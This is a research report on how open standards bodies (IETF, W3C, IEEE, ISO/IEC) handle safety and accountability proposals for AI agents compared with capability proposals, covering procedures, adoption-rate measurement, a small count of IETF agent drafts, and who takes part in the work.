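# Do safety proposals succeed in open technical standards bodies?

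## How standards bodies turn proposals into standards

Open technical standards bodies are organisations in which engineers, companies and governments agree on shared specifications for technology. Their documents cover matters as different as how a browser requests a page and how a company manages the risks of its software. In 2010, Biddle and colleagues counted more than 250 technical standards in the design of a single laptop, according to Schiff (2026) in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*.

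AI systems increasingly rely on open technical standards. These systems include AI agents, which use an AI model to take actions on someone's behalf, often across several services. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols for the internet, including the one browsers use to fetch web pages. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes specifications for other parts of the web, such as the style sheets that control how pages look and many of the browser functions available to websites. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes standards on subjects from Wi-Fi to the ethics of system design. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly develop standards for information technology, including AI.

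Proposals for safety, accountability and audit may lose out in these bodies to proposals that add functions, because people whose employers sell products do much of the work. A new function can earn the employer money, while a record of what a product did costs money to keep and may later serve as evidence against the company. Schiff warns that lawmakers are handing decisions to "relatively opaque (and sometimes captured) technical bodies", where "captured" means steered by the industry concerned.

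The opposite expectation is that standards bodies will adopt safety proposals because implementers and regulators need them. Schiff's account supports this one too. Lawmakers lack the time and expertise to settle technical details, so they rely on standards bodies to turn principles such as fairness and transparency into workable requirements. Regulators then need a finished standard to cite, and companies subject to the law need one to follow. Both expectations could be right at different stages of a proposal, because a committee may willingly publish a safety standard if nobody has to use it.

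### Two kinds of contribution

A safety-oriented contribution is a proposal whose main purpose is to prevent harm, to limit or record what a system does, or to make someone answerable for it. Two clear examples are a common format for logging an AI agent's actions and the proposal to set up the W3C's Privacy Working Group, which develops ways to protect web users' personal information.

A capability-focused contribution is a proposal meant mainly to let systems do something new or work together better. At the W3C, for example, the Web Payments Working Group develops a standard way for websites to take payment through the browser, and the Devices and Sensors Working Group develops standards that give web pages access to hardware such as motion sensors.

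Agent authentication, which lets an agent prove to a service what it is and for whom it acts, can serve both capability and safety. A shop that can recognise agents can sell to them, which is a new capability. The same proof lets a bank trace a disputed payment to the person who authorised it. It is sensible to classify such proposals by the problem they mainly solve. A proposal is safety-oriented if its credential names the responsible person, limits what the agent may do and lets that person revoke the credential, and capability-focused if the credential simply opens more services to agents.

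Safety, security and accountability are also separate goals. Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer's records. Safety means preventing such harm, including when every component works as its makers intended. Security means protecting against adversaries, such as an intruder who tricks the agent into deleting the records. Accountability means being able to establish who authorised the agent and who must answer for the loss. It often depends on a delegation chain, the record of who authorised whom as a task passes from a person to an agent and on to other agents. Progress on one goal may not help the others, and can hinder them. For example, encryption that keeps intruders from reading an agent's messages can also keep investigators from reading them. The IETF has worked on security for decades, so its successes with encryption are weak evidence about how it will treat proposals for audit.

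### The IETF

Suppose an engineer has written a format for logging the actions of AI agents and wants the IETF to standardise it. The IETF has no membership, so anyone may take part, online or at meetings. Participants contribute as individuals, even when an employer pays for their time. The engineer first posts an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its author renews it. Anyone may post one without approval, so a draft shows only that someone wrote it.

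The draft then needs a working group, which the IETF charters to produce specified documents. More than 100 exist, and one may already have a suitable charter, the text that defines what a group may and may not work on. If none does, the engineer has to help start a new group. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's rules, describes the process. It begins with an area director, one of the people who manage the IETF's seven subject areas. The director may ask for a "Birds of a Feather" (BoF) session to test interest in the new work. A topic normally gets one BoF session and can get a second in unusual circumstances, but a third is not allowed.

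Before pursuing a new group, IETF area directors look for four or five people to fill the management roles and one or two dozen more who will attend and contribute. Interest must be broad enough that the group would not look like a single vendor's project. The directors also ask whether end users want the result, and whether the IETF can influence the technology if an industry consortium is already developing it. A lone advocate for a log format would struggle to recruit enough people. The question about outside consortia is harder to answer for a protocol that companies have already built and now want the IETF to endorse.

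The area director and the prospective chair negotiate the charter. The Internet Architecture Board, a senior advisory body, reviews it, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the area directors and the IETF's chair, decides whether to approve it, ask for changes or decline. The charter's wording matters long afterwards because a working-group chair may refuse to consider input that falls outside it. An audit proposal can therefore fail without anyone judging its merits if the group's charter covers only communication between agents.

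Once a suitable group exists, it can adopt the engineer's draft as its own document. Adoption gives the group control of the text. The editor, who may still be the same engineer, must then write what the group agrees. For example, a group could adopt the log format and then make every field in it optional.

The IETF decides by rough consensus, which requires participants to address objections but not to agree unanimously or count votes. The chair judges whether the group has reached consensus, sometimes by asking people in the room to hum. Salz and colleagues give the example of a 100-person meeting that sends its conclusion to the mailing list. If only a few people on the list disagree, the conclusion stands. They also warn chairs against mistaking volume or persistence for support. Merely repeating an argument can neither block a document nor get it approved.

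When the text seems finished, the chair issues a last call for comments within the group, normally for two weeks. An area director then reviews it, a last call goes out to the whole IETF, and the IESG ballots on the document. Any area director can enter a "Discuss", which holds the document back until the parties resolve the point. A document that passes becomes an RFC (Request for Comments), the IETF's permanent form of publication. Some RFCs are standards, but others are informational or experimental, and people outside the IETF can also publish in the series.

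### The W3C

The W3C is a consortium of member organisations, but non-members can also take part. Anyone can propose a Community Group, which is a free discussion group, and W3C launches it once five people support it, according to W3C's *FAQ*. The engineer's group could write a complete specification but not issue a W3C standard, and by default it would get no help from W3C's staff.

A standard requires a working group. If an existing group's charter covers the log format, that group can adopt the specification. Otherwise, W3C has to write a new charter or amend an old one, as its *How to transition work from a Community Group to a Working Group* explains. Contributors also have to make patent commitments so that others can implement the specification safely. Member organisations appoint representatives to working groups, staff take part, and the chair can invite experts with the agreement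 of the group's staff contact. An advocate from a small charity that is not a member therefore needs an invitation. The groups are also small, typically with fewer than 15 people, under the rules in W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023).

At W3C, staff decide whether to begin work on a charter. When W3C revised its rules in 2025, it proposed recording refusals and letting five or more member representatives request an appeal, and it now lists a procedure for appealing a refusal. The revision, which took effect that August (W3C, 2025), also added a formal "charter refinement" phase. Daoust (2025), in *Process 2025*, explained that the aim was to gather objections early, before a late comment could upset a plan on which everyone else agreed. Jia (2025) reported that the whole package passed with 23 votes in support, which suggests that a few attentive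 representatives can settle a question of procedure in a consortium with several hundred members.

After refinement, the charter goes to the Advisory Committee, which has one representative from each member organisation. Under the 2023 rules, the committee has at least 28 days to review it. Staff then assess whether the members agree. The new working group publishes a First Public Working Draft, revises it, and advances it to Candidate Recommendation. Along the way, the draft undergoes horizontal review, in which W3C checks every specification for matters such as security and privacy. The Advisory Committee reviews the candidate, and W3C looks for evidence that developers can implement the specification and that their implementations work together. A log format that no one builds can stall at this point even if no one opposes it. A successful document becomes a Recommendation, W3C's term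 for a finished standard.

W3C defines consensus as substantial support with no sustained objection. A chair may still record a decision over dissent after duly considering the dissenters' concerns. Groups "should favor proposals that create the weakest objections", even over proposals that a large majority supports and a few people strongly oppose. This preference gives the same weight to a handful of objectors whether they are implementers who would be burdened by a safety requirement or privacy specialists who oppose a new function.

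Anyone, member or not, can file a Formal Objection. Staff try to mediate, even when, as W3C acknowledges, the objection is to a charter they proposed. If mediation fails, the case goes to a Council drawn from the Advisory Board, which members elect, and the Technical Architecture Group, most of whose seats members fill. The Council upholds or overrules the objection, by majority vote if it cannot agree. W3C's record of past cases lists objections to the charters of the Privacy Working Group and the Web Payments Working Group. In each case, every Council member who kept a seat accepted the staff's recommendation. Both kinds of contribution thus meet Formal Objections, though two cases are too few to establish which kind meets more.

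### The IEEE

To start a project at the IEEE, a standards committee must sponsor the work and submit a project authorisation request, which states the scope and purpose of the proposed standard and the need for it. A review committee examines the request, and the IEEE Standards Association's board decides whether the project can go ahead. An approved project normally has four years to finish.

A working group then drafts the text. In some groups, individuals take part and cast their own votes. In others, the members are organisations with one vote each, so an engineer working alone cannot be a member.

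The decisive step is a ballot of a wider group of people or organisations who have signed up to vote. The IEEE limits the share of voters from any one interest category, such as producers or users. At least 75 per cent of voters must return their ballots, and at least 75 per cent of those voting yes or no must approve. The drafters must respond to comments, and substantial changes and unresolved objections go back to the voters in another round. The Standards Association's board gives final approval. A log format with a persuasive sponsor could pass the first stage easily and meet organised resistance only at the ballot, years later.

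### ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC work through national bodies, each of which represents one country and has one vote in joint committees. The engineer cannot submit the log format alone, because under the joint rules of ISO/IEC (2026), new work in an existing committee has to come from a national body, another committee, certain officials and boards, or an international organisation with the closest grade of liaison status. Such an organisation must be a not-for-profit with members worldwide or across a broad region. It may comment, propose work and appoint experts, but it cannot vote.

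The committee's participating members, the national bodies that have agreed to vote and contribute, normally have 12 weeks to decide on a new work item. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. Four or five of the approving countries, depending on the committee's size, must also name experts to do the work. A proposal that wins the vote therefore still fails if too few countries name experts, although its proposer can ask for four more weeks to find volunteers.

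The experts, who act in a personal capacity, prepare a working draft. A committee draft then goes to the national bodies for comment. At this stage the chair looks for consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides which interests count as important, and even sustained opposition is not a veto.

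All national bodies, including those outside the committee, then have 12 weeks to vote formally on an enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second condition can be harder to meet. If 30 participating members vote and no other country does, 20 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the 10 against are too many. The draft needs 23 votes in favour, so eight countries can block it. A revised text then goes to a final six-week vote under the same thresholds, and nobody may change its technical content at that stage.

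A project can also run out of time. ISO and IEC automatically cancel any project that has not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the final stage after 36, allowing a single extension of up to a year. A committee that cannot agree may publish a Technical Specification, a lesser document, in the meantime. Opponents can therefore use delay against a contested safety proposal, and the likely result is often a weaker document.

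### Five stages of traction

Proposals can stop at many points, so this report measures success by traction, meaning how far a proposal gets through five stages: heard, adopted, published, implemented and required. The events that count as the first three stages differ between bodies.

| Stage | IETF | W3C | IEEE | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard | A BoF or working group discusses the draft | A Community Group develops it, or members discuss a charter | A standards committee considers sponsoring it | A committee studies it as a preliminary work item |
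| Adopted | A working group takes over the draft | A working group takes it on as a deliverable | The board authorises the project | National bodies approve the new work item |
| Published | RFC | Recommendation | IEEE standard | International Standard |

A proposal is implemented when working products follow it, and required when a law, a contract or a dominant customer leaves suppliers no practical choice. These stages don't have a fixed order, and browser makers often build a feature while its specification is still a draft. Some W3C groups choose to stop at Candidate Recommendation and keep updating the text there. W3C's *Considerations on the final maturity stage of group deliverables* offers guidance on this practice. A count limited to finished Recommendations would miss these groups' work. Proposals that no group ever discussed would be included if every Internet-Draft counted.

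### How a voluntary standard can bind

None of these bodies can compel anyone to use its documents, but a law may refer to a standard, which in Schiff's terms makes a voluntary document mandatory in practice. The European Union takes a softer approach, presuming that companies that follow its harmonised standards comply with the law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade generally obliges governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. National bodies may also republish ISO and IEC documents as national standards. A vote at ISO or IEC can therefore shape the rules of a country that took no part in it.

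Buyers can use procurement to pressure suppliers to follow a standard. In 2017 the United States wrote the W3C's accessibility guidelines into its rules for the technology that federal agencies buy and use. Companies could still ignore the guidelines, but they risked losing the government as a customer. Private buyers exert the same pressure when they ask a cloud supplier for certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security.

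Market pressure to adopt a standard also comes from the need to connect. Browser makers follow the web's basic protocol because their browsers couldn't load pages without it. Many safety-oriented standards lack this pressure. For example, an agent can connect to other systems without keeping a standard log. After publication, these standards become required mainly through laws, regulators and customers who demand them.

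Even a binding standard obliges companies to do only what its text requires. Schiff distinguishes standards that prescribe a process, such as carrying out an impact assessment, from those that set a result a system must achieve. Process standards are easier to verify but can become box-ticking, while result standards leave more room for invention but can be hard to audit or easy to game. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, is a process standard. A law or contract that required it would bind a company to follow certain procedures, but not to meet any particular level of product safety.

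## How to measure whether safety proposals succeed

To find out whether a standards body favours one kind of proposal, a researcher has to know how many of each kind it received as well as how many it accepted. The basic measure is the adoption rate:

adoption rate = drafts adopted ÷ drafts submitted

The counts of posted and adopted drafts must cover the same set of drafts, each followed for the same length of time. If authors post 40 audit drafts in one year and working groups adopt six of them within two years of posting, the two-year adoption rate is 15 per cent.

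Each stage after submission has a conditional rate, the share of proposals from the previous stage that reach it. For example, the publication rate after adoption is the number of proposals published divided by the number adopted. Multiplying the conditional rates gives the share of submissions that reach the final stage. Keeping the rates separate helps show where proposals fail, since a body might adopt safety drafts readily and then leave them unfinished.

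Comparing the two kinds of proposal requires a ratio:

success ratio = safety adoption rate ÷ capability adoption rate

A ratio of 1 means both kinds succeed equally often, and 0.5 means safety drafts succeed half as often. The same calculation works at any stage.

A list of finished standards can give a very different impression from the ratio. Suppose authors submit 10 safety drafts and 90 capability drafts, and working groups adopt 2 of the safety drafts and 18 of the capability drafts. The groups adopted 20 per cent of each kind, so the ratio is 1. Someone who saw only the adopted documents might think safety had been crowded out, because only a tenth of them concern safety, but safety drafts were also only a tenth of those submitted.

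A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the process is fair. People who expect a hostile reception may never write a draft, and those who persist may submit only their strongest work. In either case, the adoption rate would still look healthy. Submission counts can show that safety drafts are scarce, but finding out why requires other evidence, such as interviews with people who considered writing one.

### Base rates at the IETF

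The best figures come from the IETF because it keeps a public record of drafts that failed. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 32,872 drafts from 2000 to 2019. It reports that working groups adopt around 20 per cent of drafts and publish about 75 per cent of those as RFCs. These rates imply that about 15 per cent of drafts pass through a working group to publication.

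Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today’s IETF*, divided 8,225 RFCs by 39,719 drafts, both counted from June 1989 to February 2024, and got 21 per cent. One likely reason for the higher figure is that Huston's total includes RFCs that no working group produced.

Average success rates combine drafts with very different prospects. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) examined drafts with two to five authors submitted to the IETF between 2000 and 2003. Of the 1,326 working-group drafts, 46.8 per cent became RFCs, compared with 6.9 per cent of the 3,719 individual drafts. A safety advocate who posts a draft without a working group's backing should therefore expect it to fail, whatever its subject.

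The 46.8 per cent figure also conflicts with the 75 per cent that Khare and colleagues give for adopted drafts. Part of the gap may arise because the two studies cover different years and Simcoe and Waguespack left out drafts with one author or more than five. Until someone reconciles the figures, the best estimate of the chance that an adopted draft will be published is somewhere between a half and three-quarters.

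For 2025, the IETF counted 3,274 differently named drafts and 208 RFCs. Dividing the RFCs by the drafts gives 6 per cent, which isn't a success rate because most of the RFCs began as drafts in earlier years. RFC output has fallen since 2020, when the IETF published 309, according to *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021).

Publication has also become slower. In records of 5,707 RFCs, McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days (just over three years) in 2020. *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) traced 20 randomly chosen documents and found an average of three years and four months. Working groups took two years and ten months of that. Review by the wider IETF and final editing took three to four months each.

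Huston's slides give a much longer time, six to eight years, with no explanation of the calculation. The two studies that dated individual documents agree closely and are the better guide. Both measure only successful drafts, so a draft abandoned after four years doesn't appear in either figure. Huitema suggested statistics on abandoned drafts as a possible next step, to measure how efficiently the IETF sorts proposals.

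### What predicts success

A draft's chances of adoption depend partly on who writes it. Khare and colleagues built a statistical model of 11,632 drafts, of which working groups had adopted 17 per cent. They measured each author's influence partly by how often that person linked others in the network of mailing-list replies. Drafts were more likely to be adopted when they had at least one highly influential author, and when more of their authors ranked in the top tenth for influence. Drafts with an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper were also more likely to be adopted, while those with an author from China Mobile were less likely.

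These effects are modest. In the model, raising the influence of a draft's best-connected author by one standard deviation increases the odds of adoption by about 18 per cent, which would raise a 17 per cent chance to about 19.5 per cent. Given one adopted and one unadopted draft, using all the author characteristics to pick the adopted one would succeed about 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Predicting adoption from the number of drafts an author had submitted was no better than guessing.

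Influential authors may write better drafts, but Simcoe and Waguespack could separate the effect of an author's name from the quality of the work because busy IETF staff sometimes replaced authors' names with "et al" in the emails announcing new drafts between 2000 and 2003. Anyone could still find the names by opening the draft.

Individual drafts by a current, former or future working-group chair were 10 percentage points more likely to be published than others when the announcement named the chair, against a baseline of 5.5 per cent. Hiding the name reduced that advantage by 6.6 points. Drafts with hidden chairs were also mentioned on fewer mailing lists, which suggests that a familiar name attracts attention. However, the estimate depends heavily on 127 drafts, and the effect of hiding a chair's name disappeared once the researchers accounted for authors' past RFCs. Hiding the name of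 an author with many past RFCs still lowered a draft's chances. Missing names made no detectable difference among working-group drafts, which already had attention.

Neither study compared safety drafts with capability drafts, but their results matter for that comparison. If newcomers write most of the safety drafts and well-known engineers write most of the capability drafts, the success ratio will fall below 1 even if working groups have no view about safety. A fair comparison would match drafts by their authors' experience and by whether a group had asked for the work.

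*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), a study of a different consensus process, shows how much matching can change a result. It compares papers submitted to international meetings, including one on a management plan for Ardley Island in Antarctica. The meetings adopted 79.7 per cent of revisions to existing measures at the first attempt, but only 37.8 per cent of new proposals. Adjusting for differences between the two sets of papers reduced the gap from 41.9 to 28 percentage points. Safety proposals for AI agents may be at the same disadvantage, since many ask for something that no existing standard contains.

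### AI-agent drafts in July 2026

No one appears to have published a count that sorts AI-agent drafts into safety and capability, but the IETF's public lists make a small one possible. Three of them cover efforts to organise work on agents: *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (dmsc)*, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* and *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. In early July 2026, they had 32 entries, and the newest draft was dated 6 July.

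One entry had a newer replacement on the same list, and two pairs of drafts shared a title. Counting each of these works once leaves 29. The table sorts them by the main purpose their titles suggest.

| List | Entries | Distinct works | Safety-oriented | Capability-focused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dmsc | 18 | 17 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| agentproto | 12 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| catalist | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
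| Total | 32 | 29 | 4 | 23 | 2 |

The four safety-oriented titles cover trust negotiation between agents, a security analysis of multi-agent communication, binding messages to a "security principal" (the party on whose authority an agent acts), and an agent identity tied to a single session. The two works under "neither" are a list of terms and an overview of AI in IETF specifications. The other 23 cover topics such as gateways, discovery, use cases and carrying agent messages.

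Four drafts, or 14 per cent of the total, are safety-oriented, but this figure depends on the coding rule. Only the trust-negotiation draft has a title that clearly indicates accountability measures, namely records of delegation and provenance. Counting it alone gives 3 per cent. Adding every draft with "Secured" in its title to those four gives seven drafts, or 24 per cent. The session-identity draft is a borderline case, like other proposals for agent authentication. Reading the full texts could change how several drafts are classified.

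No working group had adopted any of the 32 drafts. The IETF's naming convention puts "ietf" second in the file name of any draft a working group owns, and none of these file names had it. We can infer almost nothing from this about how the IETF treats safety. The IETF still listed agentproto and dmsc as BoF sessions for its July meeting, so neither could adopt a draft. Catalist was a coordination effort that was never meant to become a working group, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. With no adoptions of either kind, the success ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

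The lists also miss relevant work. The IETF's index of all current drafts for 18 November 2026 includes one on evidence about the delivery of agent controls and another on preserving claims from AI evaluations. Judging by their file names, both appear safety-oriented, but neither was on the July lists. If people who write about audit tend to work outside the groups devoted to agent communication, the 14 per cent figure is too low. A better count would search the whole index for drafts about agents and then classify the results.

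### How little a dozen drafts can prove

Suppose IETF working groups had decided on a small batch of agent drafts, adopting 2 of 12 safety drafts and 9 of 30 capability drafts. The adoption rates would be 16.7 and 30 per cent, giving a success ratio of 0.56. Safety drafts would seem to succeed only a little more than half as often as capability drafts.

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved that ratio. The usual method takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.59, and calculates its standard error from the four counts:

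standard error = √(1/2 − 1/12 + 1/9 − 1/30) = 0.70

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.59, from −1.97 to 0.79. Converting those limits back from logarithms gives ratios of 0.14 and 2.2. The data are compatible with safety drafts succeeding anywhere from about a seventh as often as capability drafts to just over twice as often.

A single decision can change the ratio substantially. If a group had adopted a third safety draft, the ratio would have been 0.83. With six times as many drafts (72 safety and 180 capability) and the same adoption rates, the interval would run from 0.32 to 0.98, which barely excludes 1, the ratio that indicates equal treatment. The formula is only approximate when so few drafts succeed. It also treats each draft as independent, so it understates the uncertainty when one team has written several.

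A run of failures is also weak evidence. If every draft has a 20 per cent chance of adoption, there is about a 7 per cent chance that all 12 drafts in a set will fail. For four drafts, the number of safety-oriented works on the July lists, the chance is about 41 per cent.

### What distorts the count

A larger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct errors in the data. The most serious error is to treat undecided drafts as failures. In Huitema's sample, a proposal for running WebSockets (a two-way connection between browser and server) over a newer version of the web's protocol was adopted in about two months, while an extension to a network-routing protocol took two years. A draft on agent audit from the spring of 2026 could still be waiting at the end of 2027, and that would not be unusual. If safety drafts are newer on average than capability drafts, counting undecided drafts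 as failures will make the success ratio look worse than it is.

Longer follow-up can change the result substantially. Among the papers in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* that sought a formal measure, the adjusted gap between revisions and new proposals was 20.3 percentage points at the first meeting. It fell to 10.3 points when the analysis followed the papers for two more meetings. A study of the IETF could count adoptions within two years of each draft's first posting and leave out drafts less than two years old. It could also use the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival. This method includes each undecided draft up to the last date on which its status is known.

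A draft's expiry after six months is a poor sign that the proposal has failed, because authors can keep renewing their drafts. Huston found one draft still in the repository after 22 years and 8 months.

Duplicates are harder to remove than the July lists suggest, because adoption creates them. A working group normally posts an adopted draft under a new name. Suppose authors make 100 proposals, of which groups adopt 20 and publish 15. Counting file names would give 120 drafts and a publication rate of 12.5 per cent, when the true rate is 15 per cent. Perkins, Castro and colleagues (2026) warn in *Analysing Internet Standards Data* that drafts can also pass through several groups, change authors or replace one another. Adjusting for employers brings a similar problem, because one employer can appear under many names. Perkins and colleagues found 282 variants of "Huawei" in the IETF's database.

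Mergers can also distort the count. If three teams propose log formats and a working group combines them into one document, a count of file names might show one success and two failures, although all three teams got much of what they wanted. A merger can also be wrongly counted as a success if the group adds an audit draft to a larger protocol but drops the audit requirements. Researchers should instead check whether the main requirement of each original draft survived.

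An adoption rate that starts from individual drafts would miss some successful security work. Huitema's sample includes TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and a document retiring two weak encryption methods. Both began inside working groups, with no individual draft to adopt. Other documents are published without being adopted. No group in the IETF's security area wanted a short specification for storing details of how encryption keys were generated when its author presented it there, and the author then published it as an independent RFC.

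Classifying whole documents also misses safety text in capability proposals. *Taxonomy for Agentic AI Use Cases* (Schott, 2026) has short sections on accountability and safety alongside others on how agents find tools and advertise what they can do. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) is mainly about how agents exchange messages, but it also covers secure communication and agent identity. If a working group adopted either document, it would be counted as a capability success and not as a safety success.

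Counting such a document as a safety success would be too generous, however, because a paragraph about accountability may not require anyone to do anything. A second measure could count individual requirements. IETF documents use words such as "MUST", "SHOULD" and "MAY" to mark how binding each requirement is, and McQuistin and colleagues have already counted these words across RFCs by computer. A researcher could use the same words to check whether a logging rule that began as a "MUST" was still a "MUST" at publication.

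The labels authors give their drafts are also unreliable. Four titles on the dmsc list contain the word "Secured", but only one of those drafts is presented as a security analysis. The others are an architecture, a set of gateway requirements and a problem statement, and they take the word from the name of the effort. People who propose capabilities have reason to describe them as safe, since reviewers will ask about risks. It would be better for two people to independently classify each draft by its stated problem and requirements, before they know whether a group adopted it. Their rate of disagreement would show how much the result depends on judgement.

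Adoption rates from different bodies are not directly comparable. The IETF's denominator includes proposals with no support beyond their authors. If AI tools make drafts easier to write, that denominator will grow and the rate will fall, even if working groups judge proposals as before. A new work item at ISO usually has the backing of a national body or a committee before the vote, so a higher approval rate there would not show that ISO is more welcoming. Comparing safety and capability proposals within each body avoids this problem if the body keeps a record of rejected proposals.

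## Who does the work and which proposals get attention

Before a group can judge a proposal on its merits, people have to spend time on it. An editor keeps the text current and answers objections, reviewers read it, and a chair puts it on a meeting agenda. Employers pay for much of that time, so they have a large say in which proposals get attention.

### Expert time and meeting slots

In 2025, 3,112 people wrote drafts for the IETF, and participants sent 143,903 messages to its mailing lists, nearly 400 a day. No one can follow all of that, and choosing drafts by familiar authors saves time. This may explain Simcoe and Waguespack's finding that having a chair's name on an individual draft helped it.

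Meeting time is also tight. The IETF's record of its July 2026 meeting in Vienna lists 13 presentations for one session of the working group on workload identity, which covers how pieces of software prove to each other what they are. A proposal on delegation at each hop between systems was eleventh. A proposal that far down the list may get little discussion even if everyone likes it.

Safety proposals got short slots in Vienna as lightning talks, but nobody has to read a draft because it was presented in one. Of the 21 lightning talks, four had titles that mentioned agents, including one about accountability and another about delegation.

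People who draft standards are scarce too. In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing the standards that support the EU's AI Act. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, had about 200 people registered for its November 2025 meeting, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But an officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write the standards, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU.

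Safety text can stall without anyone opposing it. JTC 21 set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks to finish its risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. The ETUC appealed in its newsletter for more contributions to a standard on dataset quality. At the November meeting, European Commission officials blamed the committee's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

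Suppose an engineer wants the IETF to publish a format for logging agents' actions. This would typically take about three years, or roughly 150 working days at one day a week. A company that sells agent software might pay for those days if the format helped its sales. An engineer without such an employer has to find the time elsewhere or let the draft expire. Unfunded proposals probably lapse more often, but no one appears to have counted funded and unfunded drafts separately.

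### Who takes part

Business supplies the largest share of participants wherever figures exist.

| Group | Business or industry | Academia | Civil society | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF, 2025 survey | 53.3% | 22.2% | 9.2% | IETF |
| JTC 21, members found online | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% | Corporate Europe Observatory |
| French national AI committee | More than half | 18% | 4% | Corporate Europe Observatory |
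| UK national AI committee | More than half | About 20% | 2% | Corporate Europe Observatory |

Civil society's share is about 9 per cent in both the IETF, which anyone can join, and JTC 21, which admits people mainly through national standards bodies. The figures come from different methods, but they suggest that letting anyone join is not enough to bring in many people from charities and campaign groups.

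In the IETF's survey, 40.6 per cent of respondents were from Europe, 35.9 per cent from North America, 11.2 per cent from Asia and 3.2 per cent from Africa. Four-fifths were men. The survey had 1,480 respondents, equivalent to about 17 per cent of the year's 8,590 participants, so the shares among all participants could be noticeably different. In the same survey, 63.65 per cent of respondents were corporate employees, about ten percentage points above the figure for business in the table.

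Respondents' motives included representing an employer or client and broader goals such as making the internet work better. An earlier IETF survey, in 2023, found that personal interest and a specific technology mattered more to participants than their employers' goals. But an engineer who cares about a protocol may still be able to work on it only because a company finds it useful.

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, had 39 participating countries and 26 observers in August 2024. These totals show little about who does the work. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. It also found the names of editors for seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was considering, and six of these editors represented companies.

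### The dispute over the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory built its own list of JTC 21's members because the committee doesn't publish one and the secretariat didn't answer its request. Researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members, then added a few from other online sources. Of the 143 people they found, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities or think tanks, and 13 civil society.

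The list was incomplete, and the researchers couldn't confirm every membership. They saw no reason to think that self-reporting skewed the list towards one group, but consultants advertise their expertise on LinkedIn, so they may be easier to find there than trade unionists or civil servants.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the committee's membership at more than 200 and agreed that industry was still the majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also argued that civil society had more experts in this committee than in those for other product safety laws.

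In February 2026, the European Commission gave a different picture in its reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 had sent to its members in March 2025, which showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply gave no response rate or breakdown, and the full results are on a platform that only members and certain officials can use.

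The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. Company representatives alone were 38 per cent of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found. If all 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-company share would be 62 per cent, and the same list would support the Commission's claim. A consultant's independence depends on who their clients are, and consultants don't have to disclose that.

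Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The IETF already publishes much of the equivalent information. Its list for a meeting in March 2024 names 1,258 attendees, with their countries and, for many, their organisations.

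Even a perfect headcount would be a poor measure of influence. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries voice similar opinions, and all of them had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee agreed on. However, a body representing small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, and the trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness.

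### What taking part costs

Attending the IETF's week-long meeting in Vienna cost at least $950 before tax in person, or $270 online, according to the IETF. Full-time students paid $165 in person or $60 online. The IETF meets three times a year, so an engineer who attended every meeting in person for three years at the $950 rate would pay $8,550 in fees, plus travel. Attending online would cost $2,430, but the IETF waives remote fees without asking for a reason.

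Nearly 40 per cent of the IETF's published standards have authors who never attended in person, according to Digital Watch's summary of an Internet Architecture Board session (*Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy*). Fees are therefore a smaller barrier than the working time a proposal needs.

In Europe, people usually have to join a national standards body, which may charge a membership fee, and then ask to join its delegation. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, while a small charity may struggle to join one. A participant from one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

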